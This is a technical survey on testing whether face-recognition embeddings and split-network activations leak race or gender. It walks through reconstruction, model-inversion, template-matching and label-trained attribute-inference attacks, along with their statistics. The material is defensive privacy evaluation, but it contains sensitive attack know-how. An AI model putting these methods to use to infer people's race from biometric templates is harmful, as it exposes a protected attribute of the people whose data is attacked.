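*CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator extra information about parts of the face. During training, the method uses CLIP to choose the text that best describes the eyes, nose, mouth and other features in each picture. A small network learns to predict these descriptions, in numerical form, from the embedding. During an attack, the attacker has only the embedding, so the network predicts the descriptions from it and the generator receives both.

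At a false match rate of 0.1%, 81.7% of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings matched another LFW picture of the same person. Without the descriptions, only 46.6% did. The true gain may be smaller, because another of the team's comparisons, apparently under the same conditions, gives 72.3% for the full method. For embeddings from another network, ElasticFace, the method reached 59.6%, only slightly better than an earlier attack's 58.6%.

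The descriptions add no new information about the victim, because the attacker predicts them from the embedding. But they help the attacker learn which features to look for, and CLIP produces them without human labelling. If a tester added descriptions of race, the attacker would in effect have race labels. Even descriptions of eye shape or lip fullness may correlate with race. A tester who uses this method should report its results separately from those of attacks trained only on pictures and representations.

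### Tuning the attack to the defence

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) shows how much a fixed attack can miss. The October paper follows the July study by Torp and colleagues and also studies attackers who generate faces of people in a network's training data. The standard attack searches a generator's outputs for a face that the network assigns to a chosen person. Smith and colleagues changed only the loss that guides the search and the size of its initial steps, which they made ten times larger.

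The table gives the share of generated faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person, for ResNet-152 networks trained on the FaceScrub dataset.

| Defence | Standard attack | Best of the standard and adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% |

For NegLS, measured leakage rose to 6.6 times its original value. NegLS weakens the signal that guides the search, so the standard attack stalls even though the network still contains the information. One of the new losses avoids a similar problem with ordinary cross-entropy, where the signal for the chosen person is proportional to 1 − p, and p is the probability the network gives that person. That signal vanishes as p approaches 1. The new loss replaces 1 − p with about 1.05 − p, which leaves a signal of about 0.05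 even when the network is certain.

AT-AT remained effective, but Smith and colleagues don't consider it a practical defence because it deliberately makes the network easy to fool with small changes to a picture. The results also depended on which classifier was used to identify the generated faces. For one network, the first classifier assigned only 43% of them to the right person, while a second assigned 90% of the same faces correctly.

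A race penalty could also make an attack stall, though neither this study nor the July study tests one. Lei and colleagues found that the distances between representations were much smaller in NoPeek networks during the search. If the attacker keeps the original settings, the term R for realistic faces can then outweigh the distance to the target. The tester should rescale the distance for each network and try several losses and step sizes, including much larger steps than usual.

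### Changing one attribute and watching the output

An attacker can also try to infer race without reconstructing the victim's face. In *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to edit pictures of strangers into versions that differed mainly in one attribute, such as racial appearance. They ran all the versions through a network trained to identify people and noted which one received the highest score for the victim. They then added up the score differences over 100 sets of pictures to predict the victim's attribute.

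The attack identified gender with about 94% accuracy and racial appearance, divided into four equally common groups, with about 84%. It needed neither the model's weights nor pictures of the victims. A white-box search through a generator identified gender perfectly, but its results for race varied more between groups. Struppek and colleagues suspect that the uneven racial mix in the generator's training data caused this.

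The original method attacks a classifier that identifies people from a fixed list. A tester could adapt it to stored embeddings by checking which version of each stranger's face is closest to the victim's embedding. If the embedding hides race, no one race's versions should be consistently closer. But the attacker needs a race classifier to check that the edits worked, so this test belongs with those that use label-trained attackers.

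### Attacks to include in 2026

A defence that has only been tested against a decoder like NoPeek's, which produces blurry images, may still fail against an attacker who combines faint traces in the representation with what a generator has learned about faces. The results for HFCF and MinusFace show that even success against a much newer attack may not last.

A test should therefore include at least one attack from each family and report the most successful one:

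| Attack | For activations | For embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Train on pixel error, using protected activations | Train on pixel error, using protected embeddings |
| Search | DRAG, with the weights | DiffMI, with the weights |
| Generator with the representation as input | Train a mapping from the activations to the embedding that the generator expects | Face embedding mapping; CLIP-FTI as a separate result |
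| Tuning | Several losses, step sizes and distance scales for each network | The same |

The mapping for activations is an untested extension of Han and colleagues' method. It may work poorly if the age estimator keeps little information about identity, but the control on the unprotected network would show that.

The DRAG search takes the most time. Lei and colleagues report about 33 minutes per run on a professional graphics card. At one picture per run, the 1,150 test faces in the specification would take 26 days on one card, and testing the unprotected network would take another 26. A tester could run the faster attacks on everybody and start DRAG with 200 people. With four equal groups, the margin of error around chance would then be about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious leak but too large to confirm that a network meets the 27.5% pass mark. A network that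 passes this first round would still need the full test.

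## Judging whether the attribute shows in reconstructed images

A reconstruction attack produces pictures, but someone still has to judge whether they show the person's race. Vepakomma and colleagues judged this by eye. They also measured the pixel error between original and rebuilt faces, but warned that it doesn't capture what the picture means. They proposed a large survey in which people would guess the sensitive attribute from the rebuilt pictures, to see how close the guesses come to chance. A race classifier can also make these guesses for thousands of pictures with little effort.

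### Scoring three versions of every face

The tester runs the same classifier on three versions of each test face:

1. **The original picture.** This score shows how well the classifier works when nothing is hidden.
2. **The reconstruction from the unprotected network.** This shows how much race the attack can recover without a defence.
3. **The reconstruction from the protected network.** A defence that hides race should bring this score down to chance.

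The tester then repeats all three measurements for an attribute the defence was not meant to hide, such as gender. The balanced accuracies below are invented for illustration.

| Pictures | Race, four groups | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80% | 96% |
| Reconstructions, unprotected network | 62% | 88% |
| Reconstructions, protected network | 34% | 85% |

Chance accuracy differs between the race and gender columns, so we compare margins over chance. The protected network keeps 9 of the 37 points above chance for race (24%) and 35 of the 38 for gender (92%), so the protection is fairly specific to race. If gender accuracy had fallen to 58%, only 21% of its margin would remain, and the defence would have damaged the whole image.

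Testing a small difference in accuracy requires pairing the two versions of each face. If gender accuracy on 400 faces falls from 88% to 85%, for example, the classifier might have got 40 faces wrong that it got right before, and 28 right that it got wrong before. The difference of 12 faces has a standard error of √(40 + 28) = 8.2, so it could easily be chance.

FairFace is a reasonable choice of classifier. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that it was 10 to 17 percentage points more accurate on race than DeepFace, a common alternative, on the Chicago Face Database, and 3 to 8 points more accurate on generated faces. But Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* that FairFace is only about 71% accurate on its own dataset, which has seven racial categories. They therefore tested only on faces whose originals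 it had labelled correctly. This removes many of the classifier's errors but limits the result to people whose race is easy to classify, so a tester should report the score for all faces too.

### A worked example with 400 faces

Suppose the test has 100 faces from each of four groups, and the reconstructions from the protected network look ruined. The classifier nevertheless assigns 136 of them to the right group, which is 34%. Guessing would get 400 × 0.25 = 100 right on average, with a standard error of

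√(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 8.7

The result is (136 − 100) / 8.7 = 4.2 standard errors above chance. Guessing would do this well less than once in 10,000 tests, so race leaks even though viewers might not notice it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 39%, entirely above the 27.5% pass mark in the specification.

An average of 34% can come from very different situations. The classifier might do slightly better than guessing on everybody. It would also score 34% if 48 of the reconstructions showed race perfectly and the other 352 showed nothing, since it would get 48 + 352 / 4 = 136 of the 400 right. The second case is much worse for those 48 people. The tester can look for it by checking whether the classifier is usually right on the faces where it is most confident.

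The standard error assumes 400 different people. Four pictures each of 100 people would provide less evidence, because errors on pictures of the same person tend to be correlated. A shuffling test doesn't need the standard error formula. The tester reassigns the race labels at random among the people, counts the matches, repeats this several thousand times, and checks how often the count reaches 136.

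A test of 400 faces, like the first DRAG round with 200 people, can show that a network fails but not that it passes, because the margin of error around a score of 26% would still reach about 30%.

#### Uneven groups

Now suppose that 280 of the 400 faces are white and each of the other three groups has 40. A decoder that reconstructs every face as white then has a raw accuracy of 70% but a balanced accuracy of 25%, which is chance level.

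Raw accuracy makes some published results hard to interpret. *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2023) reports that a classifier's average accuracy on 40 attributes of CelebA faces was 91.7% on the original images, and 76.6% and 80.5% on the reconstructions from two attacks. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer for each attribute, so the last two figures may suggest a more serious leak than there was.

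### Image similarity says little about race

Most reconstruction studies don't use an attribute classifier. Qiu and colleagues, for example, score their attack with four measures of similarity between the reconstructed and original images, including SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares them using the internal layers of an image network.

Such measures don't match human judgements well even for privacy in general. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compares the two for 14 networks. The rank correlation with human judgements was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. If no two networks tie, SSIM put about 65% of the pairs of networks in the same order as people did, and LPIPS about 70%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

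For race, the mismatch can be larger. Laszkiewicz and colleagues studied upsampling, in which a program turns a 16 × 16 pixel image into a detailed face. The task resembles a reconstruction attack because the program has to fill in detail missing from the input. They trained five methods twice, once on FairFace, where the seven racial groups are about equally common, and once on a subset in which more than 80% of the faces are labelled "White". They tested both versions on 200 faces from each group.

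| Method | LPIPS distance, mostly white training set | LPIPS distance, balanced training set | Wrong race, mostly white training set | Wrong race, balanced training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.24 | 0.24 | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 0.18 | 0.16 | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp | 0.17 | 0.16 | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior Sampling | 0.27 | 0.29 | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 0.23 | 0.20 | 68% | 36% |

A lower LPIPS distance means two pictures are more similar. With a training set of mostly white faces, race errors nearly doubled for DDRM, a diffusion method, but its LPIPS distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.23. Posterior Sampling had the highest LPIPS distance of the five methods with that training set, yet it made the fewest race errors. A tester who chose the attack with the lowest LPIPS distance would therefore not have chosen the best one for detecting race.

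### Generators fill in the commonest face

The DDRM result also shows that a poor choice of generator can hide a leak. The tiny input pictures were the same in both tests, so they contained the same information about race. DDRM reproduced the right race for 64% of the faces when trained on the balanced set, but for only 32% when trained on the mostly white one. Part of the difference may come from the size of the training sets, since the balanced set had about 87,000 pictures and the other about 20,000.

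To see what the methods generate when the input contains almost no information, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged the test faces of each of the seven racial groups, shrank each average to 4 × 4 pixels and generated 100 faces from it. When the methods had been trained on the mostly white set, the classifier labelled almost all of the generated faces "White". The reported largest deviations from equal shares imply that this label went to about 94% of the faces from DDRM and 97% of those from PULSE.

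A balanced training set didn't solve the problem completely. Black faces remained rare in the output of DDRM and Posterior Sampling, and PULSE now produced almost only Southeast Asian and Latino faces. Even when the training data are balanced, the tester therefore has to check which faces the generator produces from uninformative inputs.

PULSE became known for this problem in 2020, when it turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a white man. *PULSE* (2020) suggests that the method's generator produces white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) reproduces the effect with animals. When 80% of the pictures were dogs, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs and 2% of the dogs into cats. When 80% were cats, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and 1% of the cats into dogs.

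On test sets with the same proportions, these error rates would give raw accuracies of 82% and 80%. The balanced accuracies are 59% and 50.5%. In the second case, the reconstructions contain practically no information about whether the original was a cat or a dog, despite the 80% raw accuracy.

A race test should therefore use a generator that produces faces of every racial group, and generate many faces from each representation with different starting noise. If 40 of 100 faces generated for a typical Black person are Black, compared with 25 of 100 for everyone else, the representation leaks race. Generating only one face per person would make that difference harder to detect.

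### Errors of the race classifier

An imperfect classifier usually makes a leak look smaller. Suppose it labels 80% of faces correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the other three groups. If it then assigns the right race to 34% of the reconstructions, about 37% of them show that race. Real classifiers make less even errors. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, investigated why commercial gender classifiers were significantly less accurate on dark-skinned women than on any other group.

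When a classifier is more accurate for some groups than others, it is hard to say why its results differ between them. *FairDeFace* (2025) applied DeepFace to faces before and after anonymisation by three generator-based methods. The race label stayed the same for about half of the faces and changed most often for Black faces. The anonymisation may have changed Black faces more than others, or DeepFace may have been less reliable on them. DeepFace's accuracy for each group on the original faces would help to separate the two explanations.

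Blur also makes classifiers less accurate, which matters because decoders trained on pixel error produce blurry faces. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) reports that four kinds of blur raised the odds of a wrong gender label by a factor of 2.7 to 6.5 on one face dataset, Adience, and 2.0 to 3.1 on another, UTKFace. If a classifier normally gets 5% of faces wrong, tripling the odds of an error raises its error rate to about 14%.

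#### Blur can look like specific protection

Blur may also hurt race prediction more than gender prediction. *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images* (2018) trains classifiers on sharp pictures of eyes and tests them on increasingly blurred ones. Accuracy fell faster for race than for gender, which suggests that race prediction relied on finer detail. If the same holds for faces, a defence that merely blurs everything would lower the race score more than the gender score, and would wrongly appear to target race.

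To check whether blur alone explains the result, the tester can blur the unprotected network's reconstructions to match those from the protected network, then compare the scores again. If race is equally hard to classify in both sets, blur explains the result. Training the classifier on blurred real faces would also make it more reliable. Training it on labelled reconstructions would make the test simulate an attacker who has such labels to train on.

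The classifier's scores can contain more information than its labels. Suppose it labels every blurry reconstruction "White", but its confidence in that label averages 70% for white people and 62% for Black people. Its balanced accuracy is at chance, but the AUC calculated from its confidence may be well above 0.5. Laszkiewicz and colleagues use a similar idea when they compare both the race classifier's labels and its last internal layer for the original and reconstructed face.

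#### Patterns that only networks detect

A classifier can also accept a reconstruction that no person would. Researchers usually score model inversion by checking whether a second network, trained on the same people as the network under attack, assigns each generated face to the right person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) examined this method by showing Gemini 2.0, a general model for text and images, each generated face next to four real photographs of the person and asking whether they matched.

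For one attack on a ResNet-18, the second network counted 91% of the faces as successes and Gemini only 28%. Across 27 combinations of attack, network and data, the second network accepted up to 99% of the faces that Gemini rejected.

The second network accepted 89% of the generated faces that Gemini had rejected, but only 0.9% of random real faces that the team paired with randomly chosen names, so it was not simply accepting most faces. The search had apparently added patterns that both networks respond to but that don't make the face look like the person.

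Gemini makes mistakes as well. On 215 generated faces for which at least three out of four people agreed, it accepted 95% of the faces that people accepted, but also 23% of the faces they rejected.

A model inversion attacker starts from a name, so the second network may only be returning what the attacker put in. This problem affects a race test differently, because a reconstruction attacker without race labels starts from the representation Z and can't deliberately put the person's race into the picture. If the classifier can predict the race of new people from their reconstructed images, that information must have come from Z.

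A score above chance is evidence of leakage even if it depends on patterns that people can't see, but it doesn't show that a viewer could recognise the person's race. A tester needs human viewers or a general image model to support that claim.

The race classifier should be independent of the network under test. The penalty trained that network to discard race, so a classifier built on its layers would probably miss race in the reconstructed images too.

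A general image model may refuse to answer questions about faces. ChatGPT-5 refused nearly 80% of the questions that Ho and colleagues asked about real faces. Removing the references to identity reduced this to less than 2%, but a model could also refuse questions about race. A tester should first check the model on original faces with known labels, and should count refusals separately.

### Human viewers miss cues that models use

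A model can easily predict race from a picture even when people can't recognise it. The best evidence comes from medical scans. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists generally consider this task impossible, and according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, they do no better than chance at it.

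Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the X-rays:

| Chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| At least 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| With added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | above chance |

They also reduced the pictures to fine detail only, and the networks still predicted race well when people could no longer make out any anatomy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the team couldn't identify any feature that explained the networks' predictions.

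People recognise race far better in an ordinary photograph of a face than in an X-ray. The networks had also been trained on race labels, in some tests with equally degraded images. The study therefore doesn't predict how much a classifier would detect about race in a degraded face image, but it shows that an image can look meaningless to people and still reveal race.

Human judgements remain useful for measuring what a curious server operator would see. In a survey like the one Vepakomma and colleagues proposed, viewers should also see originals and unprotected reconstructions, mixed in at random. Otherwise a low score could just mean that the viewers weren't trying. The number of faces still determines the margin of error, because different viewers' judgements of the same face are not independent.

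### Reversing shuffled embeddings

*Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to this kind of test. It covers only one protection method, PE-MIU, which aims to hide attributes such as gender without losing identity. PE-MIU cuts an embedding of 512 numbers into equal blocks and shuffles the blocks, and the recognition system compares templates in a way that allows for the shuffling.

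The team trained a decoder on unprotected embeddings and used it to rebuild faces from shuffled ones. They measured how many of the rebuilt faces the recognition system accepted as the right person at a false match rate of 0.1%. They also predicted gender from the embeddings of the rebuilt faces. Men and women were equally common, so chance was 50%. The table gives the result from the best of three gender classifiers.

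| Protection | ArcFace: accepted | ArcFace: gender | ElasticFace: accepted | ElasticFace: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% | 99.6% | 88% |
| 4 blocks | 19.2% | 57% | 23.9% | 64% |
| 8 blocks | 4.6% | 53% | 5.3% | 58% |
| 16 blocks | 0.6% | 50% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 32 blocks | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 52% |

At a looser false match rate of 1%, the system accepted up to 39.5% of the rebuilt faces. The often-quoted success rate of about 98% comes from another experiment, in which the team moved two of eight blocks. The system then accepted 89% of the rebuilt faces for ArcFace and 98% for ElasticFace. When the team moved all eight blocks, the system accepted almost none.

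With four blocks, most of the successes come from shuffles that happen to leave much of the embedding in place. The blocks can be ordered in 24 ways: one leaves every block in place, six move two blocks, eight move three and nine move all four. For ArcFace, the measured success rates were 61% with two blocks moved, 9% with three and 0.03% with four. Weighting these rates by the number of orders gives a predicted overall rate of 22%, close to the 19.2% in the table. Nearly nine-tenths of the predicted successes come from orders that leave at least half of the embedding in place.

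All 512 numbers are still in the template, and the decoder had never seen a shuffled embedding during training, so gender scores near 50% don't show that shuffling removed gender. Osorio-Roig and colleagues expect an attacker who knows the random seed to undo the shuffle and succeed almost every time. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) describes a different attack that predicted gender from attribute-protected templates with up to about 90% accuracy.

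### When the reconstruction shows somebody else

A sharp, convincing reconstruction can mislead as much as a ruined one. DecoyFace, a 2026 protection method, substitutes another person's face for the information a decoder relies on. The original code wasn't public, so Guo and colleagues attacked their own reproduction of it. A decoder trained on pixel error produced clear faces, but Face++, a commercial face comparison service, matched only 1.4% of them to the right person.

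Guo and colleagues then trained a recognition network to convert the protected templates back into ordinary embeddings, and passed these to a face generator. Face++ accepted 81.0% of the new faces. If the decoys' race is unrelated to the users' race, a race classifier would score near chance on the decoder's pictures, even though the templates contain enough information to produce recognisable faces of most users.

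The DecoyFace team trained a race classifier directly on the protected templates and did not run one on the generated faces. With labels for seven groups, the classifier was 62.2% accurate, compared with 71.3% for the same kind of classifier on the original pictures. Chance is about 14%, so the protected templates kept 84% of the original pictures' margin above chance.

A badly trained decoder can also ruin the reconstructed images. Guo and colleagues attacked MinusFace, another protection method, with a decoder first trained using the settings from the original study, and Face++ accepted none of the reconstructed faces. After they added a normalisation step and changed the training algorithm, Face++ accepted 99.8%.

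## Testing with attackers who have attribute labels

Reconstructions from DecoyFace templates were clear pictures of the wrong people, but a classifier trained on the templates could still identify race. A defence therefore also has to be tested against attackers who work directly on the representation.

### A rebuilt image can't reveal more than the representation

A decoder computes the rebuilt image X̂ from the representation Z, using learned weights and perhaps some random noise. Neither the weights nor the noise depends on the race of the person under attack. For somebody who already has Z, the image therefore adds nothing about the sensitive attribute S, so I(S; X̂ | Z) = 0. The information that Z and X̂ together contain about S can be split in two ways:

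I(S; Z) + I(S; X̂ | Z) = I(S; X̂) + I(S; Z | X̂)

The second term on the left is 0 and the last term can't be negative, which leaves

I(S; X̂) ≤ I(S; Z)

This is the data-processing inequality, and it also applies to the race label that a classifier assigns to the rebuilt face. It holds even for a powerful generator, because training provides information about faces in general, but all the generator's information about this particular person comes from Z.

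A reconstruction test can miss the attribute completely even when an attacker with labels can recover it. If a single faint number in Z identifies the group, as in the earlier example, a decoder trained on pixel error may not use it because doing so would barely improve the pictures.

The inequality limits the information available to an attacker, but not how well the attacker uses it. A badly trained classifier on Z can do worse than a good classifier on rebuilt faces, so the image test is still worth running. If race shows in the rebuilt faces, Z leaks race, but Z may still leak race even if the faces don't show it.

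### Which attacker is more realistic

One argument for testing with image reconstruction is that a reconstruction attacker needs no labelled representations. A server operator who was only curious about users' faces would probably try reconstruction first, and would also learn their race from the images.

Race labels are easy to get. Public datasets such as FairFace and RFW already include them, and an attacker without such a dataset could use an off-the-shelf race classifier to label any collection of faces, with some errors. An attacker who specifically wants to know users' race would have little reason to reconstruct their faces first. Image reconstruction is therefore a suitable test of whether race is hidden from casual viewers, but testing whether race is hard to infer requires attackers with labels.

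### From log loss to a lower bound

To see why an attacker's log loss gives a lower bound on I(S; Z), let p(S | Z) be the true probability of each group given the representation, and let q(S | Z) be the attacker's estimate. The average log loss splits into two parts:

E[−log q(S | Z)] = H(S | Z) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect attacker. The second measures how far the attacker's estimates are from the true probabilities, and it can't be negative. The log loss is therefore at least H(S | Z). Since I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z), it follows that

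I(S; Z) ≥ H(S) − log loss

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For two equally large groups, H(S) is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. If an attacker has a log loss of 0.60 nats on new people, Z contains at least 0.693 − 0.60 = 0.093 nats about the group, or 13% of H(S). The log loss measured on a finite test set is an estimate, so it needs a margin of error.

Öztürk and colleagues measured a log loss of 0.299 nats for a neural network that predicted gender from unprotected ArcFace embeddings. The entropy of gender in their test set was 0.681 nats, so the embeddings contained at least 0.382 nats of information about gender, or 56% of the total. A linear attacker's log loss of 0.622 nats would have established a lower bound of only 9%.

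Overconfidence can make this bound useless. Suppose an attacker is right about 60% of people but always gives its guess a probability of 90%. Its log loss is 0.98 nats, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving both groups a probability of 50%. If it made the same guesses but gave each a probability of 60%, its log loss would be 0.673, proving a leak of at least 0.020 nats.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem because it ignores confidence. For two equally common groups and a balanced accuracy b of at least 50%,

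I(S; Z) ≥ log 2 + b log b + (1 − b) log(1 − b)

For b = 0.6 this again gives 0.020 nats, regardless of how confident the attacker claims to be. On one version of TEMPER, Öztürk and colleagues' method for removing an attribute from finished embeddings, a neural network had a log loss of 1.057 nats but a balanced accuracy of 54.5%. We can't conclude anything from that log loss, but the accuracy suggests a small leak.

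### A protocol for label-trained attackers

1. **Fix the defence.** The developer finishes training and makes no further changes in response to the attacks.
2. **Prepare the attackers' data.** The tester runs labelled faces through the protected network and keeps the test people out of the set.
3. **Train several kinds of attacker from scratch.** They share nothing with any classifier used to train the defence.
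4. **Repeat with better data.** New attackers train on labelled faces from the same source as the test faces.
5. **Test on new people and report the highest balanced accuracy.** The tester runs the same attacks on the unprotected network as a control.

Testing on new people matters because an attacker can memorise the people in its training data. A neural network attacking one TEMPER model predicted gender correctly for 88.7% of its training images, but its balanced accuracy on new people was 51.7%.

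Öztürk and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- a neural network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units;
- a linear classifier;
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which lets the 1, 11 or 51 most similar labelled templates vote;
- a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between groups.

Testing with a single kind of attacker was not enough, because the strongest kind varied. Across 196 settings of earlier protection methods, the neural network was strongest on 127 and the support vector machine on 46. On TEMPER models with a heavy penalty, the linear classifier was strongest in 14 of 41 cases. In another experiment, the neural network scored 50.0% on gender while the nearest-neighbour attacker scored 64.3%, although those templates were almost useless for recognition.

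These attackers were built for templates of at most 512 numbers, but the activations that a phone sends can contain thousands of numbers arranged like an image. So for the age estimator, the tester should add an attacker that begins with convolutional layers, perhaps a copy of the server's half of the network retrained to predict race.

The attackers' training faces should also have the same age distribution in every racial group. Otherwise an attacker may learn to guess race from age. That rule fails on the age-matched test faces, and relying on it in training could keep the attacker from learning other traces of race. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) balanced their attackers' data for the same reason in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*.

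#### Noise when reporting the best score

To measure how far the best score exceeds chance when nothing leaks, Öztürk and colleagues shuffled the labels among people 1,000 times and recalculated the best score each time. The 97.5th percentile of these scores was between 50.0% and 51.4% for gender and between 25.4% and 25.7% for ethnicity, depending on the setting. Their thresholds for near-chance scores, 52.5% for gender and 27.5% for ethnicity, are somewhat higher.

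Their ethnicity test had 10,877 people. With the 1,150 people in the age estimator's specification, a single attacker has about a 2.5% chance of exceeding 27.5% by luck, and the best of four attackers has up to a 10% chance. The developer should either test more people or accept that a sound defence will sometimes fail the test.

#### Several pictures of the same person

A server that receives many pictures from one user can combine its guesses. If an attacker is right about 55% of pictures and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 pictures is right about 69% of the time. Errors on one person's pictures usually aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller. When Öztürk and colleagues combined several pictures into one template, gender leakage rose by at most 2.4 percentage points. One TEMPER setting rose from 52.0% to 52.9%, which put it above the near-chance mark. A test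 for a phone app should therefore also report accuracy per user.

### How much the result depends on the attacker

Early evidence that this kind of protection can fail came from text. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, and to resist a mock attacker that tried to predict the writer's race from the network's representation. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording. By the end of training, the mock attacker's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, which is chance. But a new attacker with the same design, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used to train the defence, accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 64.5% without any defence.

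Three other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results, with new attackers reaching 57.3% to 63.1%. Using five mock attackers instead of one reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. The gap probably exists because a mock attacker has to train on a representation that changes at every step, while a new attacker can train on a fixed one for any length of time.

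Öztürk and colleagues found a wider gap with faces when they trained an early variant of TEMPER at four penalty weights. The classifier used in training ended with a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8% on gender, but new neural networks reached at least 62.2% on the same models, and 84.5% at the lowest weight.

In this variant, the penalty acted on a copy of the template with added random noise, but the system stored the template without noise. Training could satisfy the penalty by making the differences between faces small compared with the noise. Scaling the stored template to a fixed length then made those differences readable again. The final method applies the penalty to the stored template.

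The other comparisons in the table come from the same study. LEACE changes embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that linear classifiers can't predict the attribute from them. IVE deletes the embedding values that are most useful for predicting the attribute.

| Protected templates | Attribute | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Gender | Linear attacker: 48.0% | Neural network: 96.0% |
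| TEMPER variant, lowest penalty weight | Gender | Classifier used in training: 51.8% | New neural network: 84.5% |
| TEMPER variant, higher penalty weight | Gender | Carelessly trained neural network: 50.0% | Carefully trained neural network: 70.4% |
| IVE, 480 of 512 numbers deleted | Ethnicity | Carelessly trained neural network: 27.3% | Carefully trained neural network: 40.4% |
| TEMPER, 128 numbers | Ethnicity | Attackers trained on VGGFace2: 36.2% | Attackers trained on RFW: 53.4% |

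LEACE stopped the linear attacker from predicting gender, as designed, but made no difference to the neural network's accuracy, which was 95.8% before the removal. A developer who tested only with a linear attacker would have reported complete protection, even though the neural network could still predict almost everyone's gender from the embeddings.

The carelessly trained networks failed because the tester hadn't rescaled the inputs or given small groups extra weight in the loss. When the templates of different people differed only slightly, the network learned to classify everyone as male. For ethnicity, it assigned 96.1% of the RFW faces to the Caucasian group, which made up 77% of its training pictures. A tester who doesn't check the attacker's predictions could mistake either result for successful privacy protection.

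#### Attackers trained on faces like the test faces

For the last row of the table, Öztürk and colleagues split the people in RFW into two halves and trained attackers on one half to attack the other. These attackers had about 19,000 templates, compared with roughly 3.1 million from VGGFace2, yet ethnicity leakage rose by 17 percentage points. A plausible reason is that the four groups are about equally common in RFW. For the two TEMPER settings with the lowest ethnicity leakage under the new attackers, leakage was still 30.0% and 28.7%.

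Training on data more similar to the test faces didn't always help the attacker. On the TEMPER variant with the higher penalty weight, gender leakage fell from 70.4% to 55.5% when the attackers trained on half of the test set, probably because they had far fewer examples. A tester should try both training sets and report the higher score. For a real service, the most informative training set would be labelled faces photographed with the same kind of phone, in the same countries and under similar lighting.

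### Matching a template against labelled strangers

An attacker with labels may not need to train anything. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler method. It exploits the tendency of face recognition systems to give higher similarity scores to two strangers of the same gender or race than to two strangers who differ. A protection method that preserves recognition may also preserve this pattern.

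To infer the gender of somebody whose protected template they have obtained, the attacker:

1. collects pictures of about equally many men and women, one per person;
2. runs them through the recognition network and the protection method;
3. compares the stolen template with each of the resulting templates, using the system's own comparison;
4. averages the ten highest scores among the men and the ten highest among the women, and chooses the gender with the higher average.

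The attacker must be able to run the protection method but doesn't need to know how it works. The team tested the attack on PFRNet, which trains a network to separate gender from identity, and on PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of the embedding. The attacker's pictures always came from a different dataset than the targets. The table compares the attack with the best of four untuned standard classifiers.

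| Protection | Attacker's faces | Target faces | Best classifier | Matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 81.4% |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFeret | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 63.1% | 89.0% |
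| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFeret | 62.1% | 83.1% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | LFW | 57.6% | 93.9% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | Adience | 59.2% | 87.8% |

When the team chose the best way to combine the ten highest scores in each case, the averages were 79.5% for PFRNet and 88.7% for PE-MIU. Even the single most similar stranger had the right gender 74.9% of the time for PFRNet and 85.2% for PE-MIU.

The team contrasts these results with average classifier accuracies of 65.2% for PFRNet and 52.4% for PE-MIU, but those figures are those of the weakest of the four classifiers. Compared with the best classifier in each row, matching is only 3 points more accurate on average for PFRNet, and in one row it is almost 14 points less accurate. For PE-MIU, the gain is 26 points. The larger gain makes sense because shuffling moves the information to unpredictable positions, which makes an ordinary classifier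 less accurate, while the system's own comparison accounts for the shuffling.

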